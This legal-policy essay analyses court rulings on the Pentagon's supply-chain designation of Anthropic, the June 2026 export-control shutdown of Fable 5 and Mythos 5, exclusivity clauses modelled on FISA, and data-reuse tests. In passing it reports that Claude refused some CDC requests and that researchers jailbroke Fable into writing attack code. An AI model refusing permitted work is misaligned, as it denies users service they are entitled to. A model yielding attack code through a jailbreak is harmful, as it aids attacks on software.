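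### The government's case

The Pentagon's main argument was that soldiers have to know whether a tool will work when they need it. Anthropic restricts Claude's use partly by contract and partly by training it to follow a set of principles and refuse certain tasks. The D.C. Circuit noted in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) that such restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. In 2025, for example, Claude refused some requests from the federal Centers for Disease Control and Prevention.

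The Pentagon also had reason to think that the company might object at a bad moment. An Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in a military operation while talking to a Pentagon software supplier. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, said its leaders told him in December 2025 that officials would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its red lines. A commander could see a supplier that must approve urgent exceptions as having something close to a veto.

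Nobody can fully inspect a large AI model, and the government feared that Anthropic might quietly build its moral views into a future version. At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The government argued that it did not have to wait for this to happen, because both statutes concern what someone "may" do. It also argued that ending its own purchases from Anthropic would still leave Claude in products it bought from other contractors.

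On free speech, Anthropic had campaigned for limits on AI for years without suffering for it, and the Pentagon had awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million in July 2025. Officials acted only after the company refused the contract term. Joel Thayer, who had filed a brief on the government's side, accepted in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) that invoking "national security" cannot end judicial review. But he argued that a company that reserves control over lawful military uses creates an operational risk that courts should take seriously.

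### The ruling against the first designation

Judge Rita Lin of the federal district court in San Francisco ruled for Anthropic on 27 August, holding that section 3252 covers covert acts such as hacking, not open disagreements about contract terms. A supplier does not become a potential adversary by asking probing questions or stubbornly insisting on its terms. If it did, the Secretary could exclude any company he found too difficult to trust, and the definition would no longer restrict him.

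She also found very little evidence of a risk. The Pentagon's entire analysis was a four-page memorandum by Michael, who warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Anthropic presented evidence that it cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has deployed it, and that the Pentagon tests each new model before use. The government did not dispute this. It argued instead that Anthropic might hide something in a later model, but Lin pointed out that many software suppliers could do that. Anthropic differed only in that it had questioned the Pentagon and explained its refusal in public.

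Lin read the two incidents differently from the government. The public health agency had been using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem. The executive who questioned the military operation had taken no further action, and before the designation, Amodei had told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to that use.

Hegseth had repeated the statute's words about less intrusive measures, but nothing in the record showed that anyone had considered a particular alternative, and his six letters to congressional committees discussed none. One obvious alternative was to stop buying Claude, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Ordinary procurement rules also appeared to offer ways of dealing with subcontractors. Pentagon regulations required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence,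 but Michael, who held a different post, had supplied it.

Lin then found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for speech protected by the First Amendment. Michael had written that the risk increased as the company began acting in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press", and Hegseth had attacked its "sanctimonious rhetoric" in his announcement. Anthropic had shown that its speech was a substantial reason for the measures. *Mt. Healthy* therefore required the government to prove that it would have taken them anyway, and Lin held that it had not. The Pentagon had accepted the same restrictions for two years without recording a supply chain concern.

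The government's other conduct made the security rationale harder to believe. Days before the designation, Hegseth had threatened to treat Claude as essential to national security under the Defense Production Act. The day after the designation, Michael emailed Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. In April, White House officials and Amodei discussed working together on Mythos, a new Anthropic model. Lin concluded that the stated reasons appeared to be a pretext.

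She also held that Anthropic should have received notice and a chance to reply beforehand, because the government had not shown that the matter was urgent. Hegseth's ban on contractors dealing with the company was the easiest part of the case, since the government conceded that no statute authorised it. Lin left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier, and she rejected Anthropic's separate claim that the president had exceeded his authority.

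### The ruling for the second designation

On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, the appeals court with exclusive authority over challenges under section 4713, upheld the second designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion and Rao joined it. The outcome depended largely on the meaning of two verbs. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in court, reports that the majority read "manipulate" as skilfully arranging, operating or controlling something, and "deny" as declining to grant or allow it. Under those definitions, a supplier's conduct can qualify without a bad motive. The majority looked at "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it", and Anthropic had restricted how its product worked.

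The majority also rejected the retaliation claim, in a passage that Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces. Katsas accepted that the First Amendment protects Anthropic's advocacy and that the exclusion harmed the company, but he found no causal connection between the advocacy and the exclusion. The Pentagon had kept negotiating after Amodei published a long article in January calling for limits on AI weapons, and it acted when the negotiations broke down. Katsas wrote that Hegseth's insulting post did not change this, because it also complained about the refusal to give the Pentagon full access.

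Anthropic also lost on procedure. The D.C. Circuit held that the Pentagon had promptly told the company about the exclusion and the reasons for it, then given it a fair opportunity to object. In its brief, Anthropic (2026) said it had received the written determination on 19 March, sixteen days after Hegseth signed it. The Pentagon reconsidered and confirmed its decision on 3 June, prompting Anthropic to file a second petition (Foretek, 2026, *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation*).

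Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, concluding that section 4713 did not authorise the designation. She read the whole list together, along with the statute's legislative history, and took it to describe "nefarious actors" who deceive their customers. Lawyers often interpret a general phrase at the end of a list in light of the specific items before it. Because "otherwise manipulate" follows "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", it plausibly means similarly hostile manipulation. Henderson objected that, on the majority's reading, a contractor that will enforce a restriction the Pentagon finds unreasonable presents "not only a risk but a certainty" of manipulation. She did not reach the First Amendment question because she decided the case on the statute.

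In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) also criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had described the threats it was worried about. The majority has a reasonable answer, which is that Congress voted for the words "any person" and could have written "adversary" again.

On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The full court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, 2026) predicted that it would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. The government had appealed against Lin's March preliminary order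 to the Ninth Circuit, but both sides had asked that court to wait for the D.C. Circuit's ruling. In the meantime the exclusion under section 4713 remains in force. In June the government also issued an export-control order against Anthropic under a different body of law.

### Why the courts disagreed

The wording explains much of why the government won in Washington, but much less of why Anthropic won in San Francisco. If the courts had exchanged statutes, Lin would have lost her argument about the word "adversary", but Anthropic would very probably still have won. Her findings of retaliation and pretext do not depend on either definition. She also found that nobody had considered less intrusive measures, and that condition is the same in both statutes.

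The majority in Washington would have had a harder time with section 3252. "Adversary" describes someone's attitude and "subvert" suggests an attack from within, so Katsas could not easily have set aside Anthropic's motives. He would have had to accept the Pentagon's view that a company with a top-secret security clearance was hostile to the United States. A very deferential court might have done that, since Michael had called Anthropic a "hostile party", but the opinion would have been much more awkward to write.

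Even so, section 4713 did not require that result, and Henderson reached the opposite conclusion from the same text. The words "any person" defeated one of Anthropic's arguments, that the statute was not aimed at an American company with no ties to foreign adversaries. But what such a person must do to fall under the statute depended on "otherwise manipulate", a phrase broad enough to support either reading.

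Deference to the executive therefore mattered more than it would have under a tighter definition. The majority said that national security assessments call for "more deference". In April, the same three judges had refused to suspend the designation during the case, contrasting a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company with judicial interference in military supplies during a war (quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Lin also accepted that courts owe the government deference on security, but thought that even maximum deference could not help a government that had identified no reason to expect sabotage.

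The judges were also reviewing different acts. Lin was reviewing the president's order to every agency and Hegseth's ban on contractors, as well as the designation. The order and the ban were abusive public announcements that went far beyond any military need, and they made the episode look like a punishment. The petitions in Washington concerned only the Pentagon's decision to remove Claude from its own supply chain, which is a more ordinary thing for a customer to do. Lin treated the social media posts as part of the conduct she was judging, whereas Katsas treated them as rhetoric around a contract dispute.

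The disagreement about retaliation is the hardest to resolve, because Amodei refused the contract term and criticised the government in the same public statement. The timing that Katsas relied on fits both explanations. Michael's memorandum is better evidence for Lin's view, because it is an official record that lists the company's behaviour in the press as a reason for the finding. The best evidence for the government is Hegseth's ultimatum, which suggests that Anthropic could have avoided everything by signing. Lin thought the government had conceded otherwise when it said in court that it feared hidden changes to Claude whatever the contract allowed. That inference seems weak, because Michael was still trying to reach a deal on 4 March. The refusal probably started the dispute, and the public criticism probably made the response harsher. If so, a "but for" test would protect Anthropic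 from any part of the response that the Pentagon would not have imposed on a company that had refused quietly.

A test that ignores motive, like the majority's, suits AI safety powers. A developer can release a dangerous model with the best intentions, so a trigger that required hostility would miss most of the danger. But a trigger that ignores motive needs tight limits elsewhere, and section 4713 sets no minimum size of harm and ends its list of acts with a catch-all. Under the FRONTIER Act's definition, an official who disregarded Anthropic's motives would still have had to identify a possible incident with more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. The official would also have had to identify one of three ways the model could help cause it, and these do not include a supplier's refusal to permit a particular use.

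## Exclusivity clauses and the switch to another statute

A tight definition restricts only the power it belongs to. An official who cannot meet the conditions of one statute may hold powers under a dozen others, and if she uses one of those, a judge reviewing her decision will not usually ask why she avoided the first statute. An exclusivity clause is meant to stop her from using those other powers instead. No federal law on AI contained such a clause in June 2026, when the Commerce Department used export law to take two of the world's most capable models offline.

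### From a voluntary review to a licence in ten days

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June, and the Federal Register published it as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Section 3 gave several agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework for developers to show the government their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. Under section 3(c), nothing "in this section" could be read as authorising a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

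Section 3(c) means only that section 3 itself gives no power to require AI licences. It does not forbid agencies to require them under another law, and section 5 preserves agencies' existing authority. Section 5 also provides that the order creates no enforceable rights against the government, so a developer could not have sued even over a clear breach of section 3(c).

Anthropic released two versions of a new model on 9 June. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against misuse by hackers. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a few trusted organisations could use it, to defend their software. The voluntary framework did not exist yet, but Anthropic had given the government a preview of the model before release, according to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026). Researchers at Amazon then found a "jailbreak", a way round some of Fable's safeguards. An official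 quoted in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* said the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release.

At 5.21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, requiring it to get a licence before letting any foreign national, including its own employees, use either model in the United States or abroad. The Miami Herald reported that the letter threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for disobedience. The law firm Spencer Fane, in *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), says Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in that time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

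### A private letter with immediate effect

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security administers export controls under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. It normally publishes rules stating which items need a licence for which destinations. But it can also privately notify a single company that a particular transaction now needs a licence because of who might receive the item. Lawyers call this an "is informed" letter, because the duty begins when the bureau informs the company. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that the bureau has used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers, often before publishing a broader rule.

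Officials sometimes need a tool this fast. If they learn that a foreign weapons programme is about to receive a sensitive machine, they can't wait for months of public comment. But the letter is fast because it skips most of the steps that restrain other powers. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau, told a House committee in July that the letter needs no formal sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications, according to S&P Global (2026). Congress has also exempted decisions under the 2018 Act from the general statute under which courts review federal agencies.

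Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the two legal grounds that Lutnick's letter cited. The first was the 2018 Act's section on interim controls for emerging technologies essential to national security. The second was a regulation that lets the bureau require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk of diversion to military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the bureau some factual basis for seeing such a risk. However, the letter covered every foreigner, including a Canadian working in Anthropic's offices, and the firm knows of no precedent for that.

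A more basic objection is that using a model may not be an export at all. Showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as exporting it to her home country, but only if someone has "released" it to her. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that a Fable user receives answers without seeing the model's source code or its weights, the numbers that make up the model. The bureau itself had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if the law already covered it.

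The government could reply that foreign companies copy American models by asking them huge numbers of questions and training their own models on the answers. The Harvard essay finds this unconvincing because the regulations do not treat giving a foreigner a compiled program as a release, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct its source code. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein 2026) offers the government a better argument. The regulations define technology to include information necessary to develop or use a controlled item. Some tools for cyberattacks are controlled items, so an answer that helps someone build one might be controlled technology. This would justify blocking dangerous answers, but to justify blocking every answer to every foreigner, the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters did not work.

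Two Republican and two Democratic members of Congress objected to the procedure in a letter to Lutnick on 18 June, published as the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026). They asked whether his department had followed the interagency and public notice process that the 2018 Act requires before the government identifies an emerging technology for control. They also asked whether unrestricted models had the same abilities. One of the four, Jay Obernolte, introduced the FRONTIER Act five weeks later.

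### The government's safety reasons

David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, gave the fullest public defence, which Rozenshtein summarises. According to Sacks, a partner trusted by both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated a jailbreak serious enough to make a cyber weapon work. He said the administration asked Anthropic to fix the fault or withdraw the model, and imposed the export control only after the company refused. Kessler later testified that the decision was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks of the model spreading. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reported that the letter gave a similar reason, the fear that the model would be diverted to foreign military intelligence.

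Anthropic disputed the facts. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it complained that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. It later tested other models and reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several less capable ones could find the same software flaws. The Amazon researchers had got Fable to write attack code for one flaw, and every model Anthropic tested could do that too. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but the government's own testers could have checked it easily. If the result is right, the Cato Institute made a good point in arguing that a consistent government would also have sent letters to other developers.

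The company's dispute with the Pentagon over its supply chain designation made the motive for the export order look worse, especially after Hegseth publicly celebrated the order. But in June 2026 no statute gave any federal official the power to halt a dangerous AI model. An official who sincerely believed Sacks's account would have had to use a power made for something else, so the switch to another statute is weak evidence of bad faith on its own.

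### How the order ended

On 26 June, Lutnick allowed a group of trusted partners to use Mythos 5 again and exempted Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for that model. He withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, and both models were available again the next day.

Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, although it also interrupts harmless coding work more often. The company also promised the government expanded early access to future models and their safeguards, advance copies of its threat reports, and staff and computing power for joint research. According to Spencer Fane, Lutnick reserved the right in his final letter to reimpose the licence requirement.

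The filter suggests that the government was worried about the jailbreak. The other commitments closely resemble what section 3 of the executive order had asked developers to do voluntarily. Kessler told the House committee that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" to hold back the models of any developer that skipped the voluntary process, S&P Global reported. OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to vetted partners after a government request, according to Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*. The newsletter Hyperdimensional had concluded by mid-June that developers in practice needed the government's explicit approval, despite section 3(c). In September, Lutnick said the administration now trusted Anthropic because "they've done what we asked" (Axios, *Lutnick*, 2026).

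Congress had not voted for this system and developers could not read its rules, though early government testing of dangerous models may well be good policy. According to the Center for American Progress, the administration finished the voluntary framework in early August and declined to publish it. The legal theory also remains largely untested. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that the department had exceeded its authority. Lutnick withdrew the controls a week later, so a court is unlikely to rule on the merits, and the government could use the same theory again.

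### The tariff ruling and what the President did next

Four months before the letter to Anthropic, the Supreme Court ruled that President Trump could not use the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA) to impose tariffs, and within hours he turned to other statutes. IEEPA lets a president who has declared an emergency over a foreign threat control many dealings in which foreigners have an interest. Presidents mainly use it for sanctions, but in 2025 Trump used it to put tariffs on goods from nearly every country.

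IEEPA lets the president investigate, block, regulate, direct, compel, nullify, void, prevent or prohibit various transactions, including "importation or exportation". The government argued that the power to regulate importation includes the power to tax it. In *Learning Resources v. Trump*, decided on 20 February 2026, six of the nine justices disagreed. Chief Justice Roberts noted that the list of powers does not mention tariffs or duties, although Congress has named them, and usually limited them, when granting tariff powers in other statutes. The government could not identify another statute in which "regulate" included taxing. "Regulate" also applies to exports in IEEPA, and the Constitution forbids Congress to tax exports.

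Three of the six also relied on the major questions doctrine, under which courts expect clear words before concluding that Congress has granted a power of great economic importance. The other three thought ordinary statutory interpretation was enough.

Justice Kavanaugh dissented, objecting that the majority's reading would let a president ban all imports from a country but not charge even a one-dollar tariff on them. He also thought the ruling might change little, because the President had merely "checked the wrong statutory box". On the day of the ruling, Trump proclaimed a 10% tariff on most imports under the Trade Act of 1974. He kept his existing tariffs on steel and cars, which were based on a 1962 law. In March, his trade representative opened investigations into dozens of trading partners under another part of the 1974 Act.

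| Law | What officials must find first | Limit on the tariff |
|---|---|---|
| IEEPA, as the government read it | An emergency caused by an unusual and extraordinary foreign threat | No cap on the rate |
| Section 122, Trade Act of 1974 | A serious international payments problem, such as a large balance-of-payments deficit | 15%, for 150 days unless Congress extends it |
| Section 232, Trade Expansion Act of 1962 | After an investigation, that imports of a product threaten national security | No cap on the rate |
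| Section 301, Trade Act of 1974 | After an investigation, that a foreign country's trade practices are unfair | Ends after four years unless the industry that benefits asks to keep it |

Kavanaugh was right that the tariffs would continue, but the switch to other statutes still limited the President. In July 2025 he had used IEEPA to add 40 percentage points to the tariff on many Brazilian goods, partly because Brazil was prosecuting its former president, Jair Bolsonaro. None of the other laws in the table lets a president do that immediately and on his word alone. So although the ruling did little for steel importers, it made tariffs harder to use for political retaliation.

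The Commerce Department's switch to export law was much easier, because an "is informed" letter has few conditions. A court could still read the export regulations as closely as Roberts read IEEPA. Using "release" to mean answering a customer's question is at least as strange as using "regulate" to mean taxing her. But a judge who rejected the letter on that basis would have blocked only the use of export law, and officials could then have looked for a third statute.

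### How Congress made surveillance law exclusive

Congress can block a switch to another statute in advance, and its best-known attempt is the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978, or FISA. Congress passed it after Senate investigators found that federal agencies had spied for decades on Americans, including Martin Luther King. FISA generally required the government to get an order from a special court before wiretapping people in the United States for foreign intelligence.

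A 1968 wiretap law had a proviso that nothing in it limited the president's constitutional power to protect the country. Like section 5 of Executive Order 14409, the proviso left officials' other powers as they were. Congress repealed it in 1978 and replaced it with a clause making FISA and the criminal wiretap laws "the exclusive means" of conducting electronic surveillance. But the section of FISA that made unauthorised surveillance a crime left an opening, because it exempted surveillance "authorized by statute" without specifying which statutes counted.

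In October 2001, President Bush secretly allowed the National Security Agency to intercept some international calls and emails of people in the United States without court orders, if it suspected a link to al-Qaeda. His lawyers at first relied mainly on the president's constitutional powers. From 2004 they also relied on the resolution that Congress had passed three days after the September 11 attacks, authorising "all necessary and appropriate force" against those responsible. The lawyers argued that armies have always intercepted enemy messages, so the resolution was a statute that authorised surveillance.

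This argument had some legal support. In *Hamdi v. Rumsfeld* (2004), the Supreme Court had held that the same resolution authorised the military to detain an American citizen captured in Afghanistan, despite a law against detaining citizens "except pursuant to an Act of Congress". But FISA already allowed 15 days of surveillance without court orders after a declaration of war, which would be pointless if a resolution to use force removed the limits indefinitely. A federal judge ruled against the programme in 2006, but an appeals court dismissed the case because the claimants could not show that the programme had monitored them. The Supreme Court never decided whether the resolution overrode FISA.

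Congress answered the argument in the FISA Amendments Act of 2008. It restated the exclusivity clause and added that "only an express statutory authorization" for surveillance could create another lawful route. A resolution about military force that doesn't mention surveillance no longer qualifies. The Act also gave the government a broad new power to target foreigners abroad without a separate court order for each one. That probably made the stricter clause easier to accept, because officials have less reason to evade a statute that lets them do most of what they want.

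Even the 2008 clause has limits. A president can still claim that the Constitution gives him a surveillance power that Congress cannot remove. The clause also covers only what FISA defines as electronic surveillance, so it leaves out most collection abroad. The Defense Intelligence Agency has bought Americans' phone location data from commercial brokers, and told a senator in 2021 that it did not think it needed a warrant. Officials can also interpret the exclusive statute broadly. From 2006 the government collected Americans' phone records in bulk under a section of FISA on records "relevant" to an investigation, until Congress ended the practice in 2015.

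### Could an official escape section 8(l)?

The FRONTIER Act's exclusivity clause, section 8(l), seems to respond directly to the events of June 2026. In the bill text on Rep. Trahan's website, section 8 would be "the exclusive means" by which any federal official, "including the President", may suspend, restrict or put conditions on a frontier model on the ground that it presents an imminent catastrophic risk. No other law would authorise such an action unless it "expressly refers to this section". An action outside section 8 would be unenforceable, and the developer could sue to stop it.

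Section 8(l)'s rule about other laws is stricter than FISA's. Since 2008, a new surveillance statute has had to authorise surveillance expressly, but it need not mention FISA. Under the bill, a law would have to refer to section 8 itself. Neither the 2018 export statute nor IEEPA does so, and the bill would override both because it would be the later law. It would have less force against future laws because one Congress cannot bind the next. The Supreme Court has held that a later statute can override an earlier one by clear implication, whatever wording the earlier one requires.

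The words "on the ground that" weaken section 8(l) because they make it depend on why officials act. An official who wanted to use export law against a frontier model could avoid the clause by citing a different concern. FISA's clause applies to what officials do, so an agent who taps a phone needs authority under it whatever her purpose.

The letter to Anthropic shows how easy such a switch might be. It described a risk that military intelligence users abroad would obtain the models, and a government lawyer could argue that this is not a catastrophic risk as the bill defines it. A foreign intelligence service could do great harm by stealing a million personnel files without reaching the bill's thresholds of 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage. On that argument, section 8(l) would not have applied, and Anthropic could have objected only under export law.

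Anthropic could reasonably have answered that the clause covers action taken "in whole or in substantial part" on the forbidden ground, so an official cannot avoid it by adding a second reason. Sacks had described the danger as a working cyber weapon, and the bill's definition includes help with cyber weapons that is not publicly available. The new filter that preceded the withdrawal was aimed at a jailbreak and did nothing to identify foreign spies. A judge could infer from this that fear of a major cyberattack was a substantial part of the real ground. But she would first have to decide that "ground" means the real reason and not merely the stated one, which the bill leaves unclear. She would then have to examine motive, which is hard to prove, as in any pretext claim, and would be harder to prove if officials were more careful than Sacks and Kessler and did not discuss their reasons in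 public.

The clause also restricts officials less when they claim less danger. The Secretary of Commerce must use section 8, with its written findings and time limits, if he believes that a model could black out a city next week. But section 8(l) does not apply if he believes that the model is a moderate security problem, so he can send an "is informed" letter the same day. An official who wants to avoid section 8's limits therefore has a reason to understate the risk. Understating it makes his action harder to defend in court, because judges defer most readily to officials who describe an emergency, and a worldwide shutdown looks excessive as a response to a moderate problem. The bill's loose definition of "imminent" helps developers here, because a broader category of catastrophic risk brings more actions under the exclusive procedure.

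Informal pressure is even harder to prevent. When the government asked OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6, it issued no order that a court could declare unenforceable. The clause covers "any action" with the purpose of limiting a model's deployment, which might include a request backed by a threat. But a developer that has agreed to a request in order to stay on good terms with the government is unlikely to sue over it.

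Congress could mostly solve the problem of stated grounds by following FISA and defining the clause by what officials do. The clause could make section 8 the only way for a federal official to order a frontier model out of general use, whatever the reason. It could also keep the bill's words "purpose or effect", so that it covered a ban on foreign users with the same result. It would need exceptions for court judgments, for sanctions on named people and for the transfer of a model's weights abroad. Drafters would probably miss some cases. For example, a model that was extremely useful for espionage but unlikely to kill anyone might fall outside both section 8 and the exceptions, leaving officials no quick way to withdraw it.

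That is a real loss of safety, and it grows as the exclusive power gets narrower. The loss would be smaller for the dangers that section 8 does cover, because the Secretary could issue a provisional order without advance notice if the risk were too urgent to wait. If the bill had been law in June, and officials had believed what Sacks described, they could still have stopped Fable on the same Friday evening. They would have had to identify the catastrophic risk in the order and send a copy to Congress within three days.

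## Legal tests for reusing information collected for safety

An exclusivity clause such as section 8(l) restricts orders against a model, but it leaves officials free to use what they have learned about the model and its developer. Lawmakers who want to control this use can borrow from three existing tests. In European data protection law, the test is whether the new purpose is compatible with the old one. In German constitutional law, it is whether the state would be allowed to collect the information again for the new purpose. In American surveillance law, the test used to be the government's main purpose in collecting the information.

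### What a safety agency knows

A regulator judging whether a frontier model is dangerous needs the results of tests in which the developer tried to get harmful help from the model, details of security flaws and, after an incident, customers' conversations. It also needs employees to come forward when their managers play down a risk.

Other parts of government would want information collected for safety. An intelligence agency could use an unfixed security flaw to break into foreign computers. The police could search customers' conversations for suspects in unrelated cases. A minister embarrassed by a news story might want to know which employee had complained. Army officers who read that a model is very good at finding weaknesses in power grids might ask for a copy of it.

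Information that a developer gives voluntarily has the least protection. No AI safety statute limits what officials may do with the threat reports that Anthropic promised them in June 2026, so any limit has to come from an agreement or from general law.

Some reuse is the reason for collecting safety information. A warning that a model can help make a virus, for example, is of little use if health authorities never see it.

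### Compatibility under the GDPR

The best-known test is in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. *Reviving Purpose Limitation and Data Minimisation in Data-Driven Systems* (2021) divides Article 5(1)(b) of the regulation into two duties. An organisation must collect personal data only for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes", and it must not process the data later in a way that is incompatible with those purposes. A new purpose is therefore lawful if it is close enough to the old one. Article 6(4) lists five factors for deciding this:

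1. any link between the old purpose and the new one
2. the context in which the organisation collected the data, especially its relationship with the people concerned
3. the nature of the data, such as whether it concerns health or criminal convictions
4. the possible consequences for those people
5. safeguards, such as encryption or replacing names with codes.

Suppose a safety office obtains customers' conversations after an incident and later uses them to check whether the developer's repair worked. The purposes are closely linked and the customers are unlikely to be harmed, so the use is compatible. Sending the same conversations to the tax authority would fail on almost every factor. In less obvious cases the result is hard to predict, because the regulation does not weight the factors and the organisation that wants to reuse the data makes the first assessment.

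The GDPR would protect only a small part of a typical safety file. It covers information about identifiable living people, and test results or descriptions of software flaws usually contain no such information. A safety office could remove the names from a developer's report and send the rest to anyone without breaching the GDPR. The regulation also does not apply to national security activities.

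Even for personal data, a legislature can bypass the five factors. They do not apply if the person consents to the new use, or if a law authorises it and is a necessary and proportionate way to achieve an aim such as protecting public security or preventing crime. A parliament could therefore pass such a law to let prosecutors use safety reports, and no one would have to argue that prosecution and safety are compatible purposes.

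Police and prosecutors work under a separate law, the Law Enforcement Directive of 2016. Under Article 4(2), they may reuse data for a different law enforcement purpose only if the law authorises them to process it for that purpose and the reuse is necessary and proportionate. Under Article 9, they need legal authority to use it for anything outside law enforcement. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice held that investigating a crime and prosecuting someone for it are different purposes, so the second needs its own justification. The directive is stricter than the GDPR in that an agency cannot authorise its own reuse of data by weighing factors. But it doesn't require the new purpose to resemble the original one, so a legislature that passes broad enough laws can let police forces share data for purposes far removed from the original.

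In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending Article 5(1)(b) through the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. Under the present text, later processing for scientific research, archiving or statistics shall "not be considered to be incompatible" with the original purpose. Under the proposed text, as reproduced by Compliance & Risks, such processing would "be considered to be compatible", "independent of the conditions of Article 6(4)". EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objects that this weakens purpose limitation, especially because the package also widens the definition of scientific research and might let commercial AI development qualify.

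How research is defined probably matters more than the new wording, because a recital of the GDPR already describes research as a compatible use. In April 2026 the presidency of the Council of the EU, where national governments are represented, suggested defining research by criteria such as independence, contribution to the public interest and verifiable results. It kept the rule that research needs no separate compatibility test. The governments agreed their position on 21 October, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). They must now negotiate with the European Parliament, whose members had proposed more than 1,000 amendments to the privacy rules, by the count in GDPR-OMNIBUS's *Data Privacy Ranking*.

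If the change passes, a safety office could more easily send customers' conversations to a university laboratory that studies AI misuse. The change would not make it easier to send them to the police, because a criminal investigation is not research.

### The German re-collection test

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court used to apply a test similar to the GDPR's, asking whether a new use of data was "incompatible" with the original purpose. It now applies a more demanding test, which it explained most fully in a case about counter-terrorism. In 2009 the Federal Criminal Police Office gained powers to bug homes, search computers remotely and tap telephones to prevent international terrorism. Lawyers, journalists, a doctor, a psychologist and members of parliament challenged these powers. The court's *Judgment of the First Senate of 20 April 2016* (2016) accepted them in principle but found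 many of the details unconstitutional, including much of the law on passing data to other authorities.

Under a test called hypothetical re-collection, the court considers whether the constitution would let the state collect the same data again, by comparably intrusive means, for the new purpose. Suppose the police may bug a flat only to prevent a terrorist attack, and they give the recordings to the tax authority. The tax authority then benefits from a bug that nobody could lawfully have planted for tax purposes. The court therefore treats each change of purpose as a new interference with the right that the original collection affected.

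The test has several steps:

1. If the same authority uses the data for the same task and to protect the same interests, the purpose has not changed. The police can follow up a lead from an old recording without new evidence of danger.
2. If the purpose has changed, the new one must be important enough to justify collecting the data by comparably intrusive means.
3. The data must also provide a specific basis for further investigation. The authority does not normally have to prove a concrete danger all over again.
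4. Data from bugged homes and remotely searched computers gets more protection. Any new use must meet the same conditions as the original surveillance, including the degree of danger.

A statute must authorise one authority to send the data and the other to receive it, a requirement the court compares to a double door. The receiving authority doesn't need the same surveillance powers itself, but its purpose must be important enough to justify the transfer.

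Two judges thought the majority applied these ideas too strictly. Justice Eichberger argued that the worst intrusion happens when the police listen, and that later uses of a lawful recording are less serious. Justice Schluckebier objected that if officers lawfully monitoring a terrorism suspect hear by chance about a lesser crime, the state may have to let it happen. The majority answered that without the requirement of comparable importance, purpose limitation would mean almost nothing in public security. That is a good reason for a general rule, but it does little for the victim of the crime the officers heard about. An AI safety inspector who found plans for a burglary in a customer's conversations would face the same problem.

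Later rulings extended the test to new ways of combining data. In *Counter-Terrorism Database Act II* (2020), the court applied it to sharing between the police and the intelligence services, and allowed data-mining in their joint database only to protect particularly important interests. In *Automated data analysis* (2023), which concerned police laws in Hesse and Hamburg, the court held that running software over stored data itself interferes with the rights of the people whose data is processed. An agency therefore cannot avoid the rules on changing purpose by analysing files where they are already stored.

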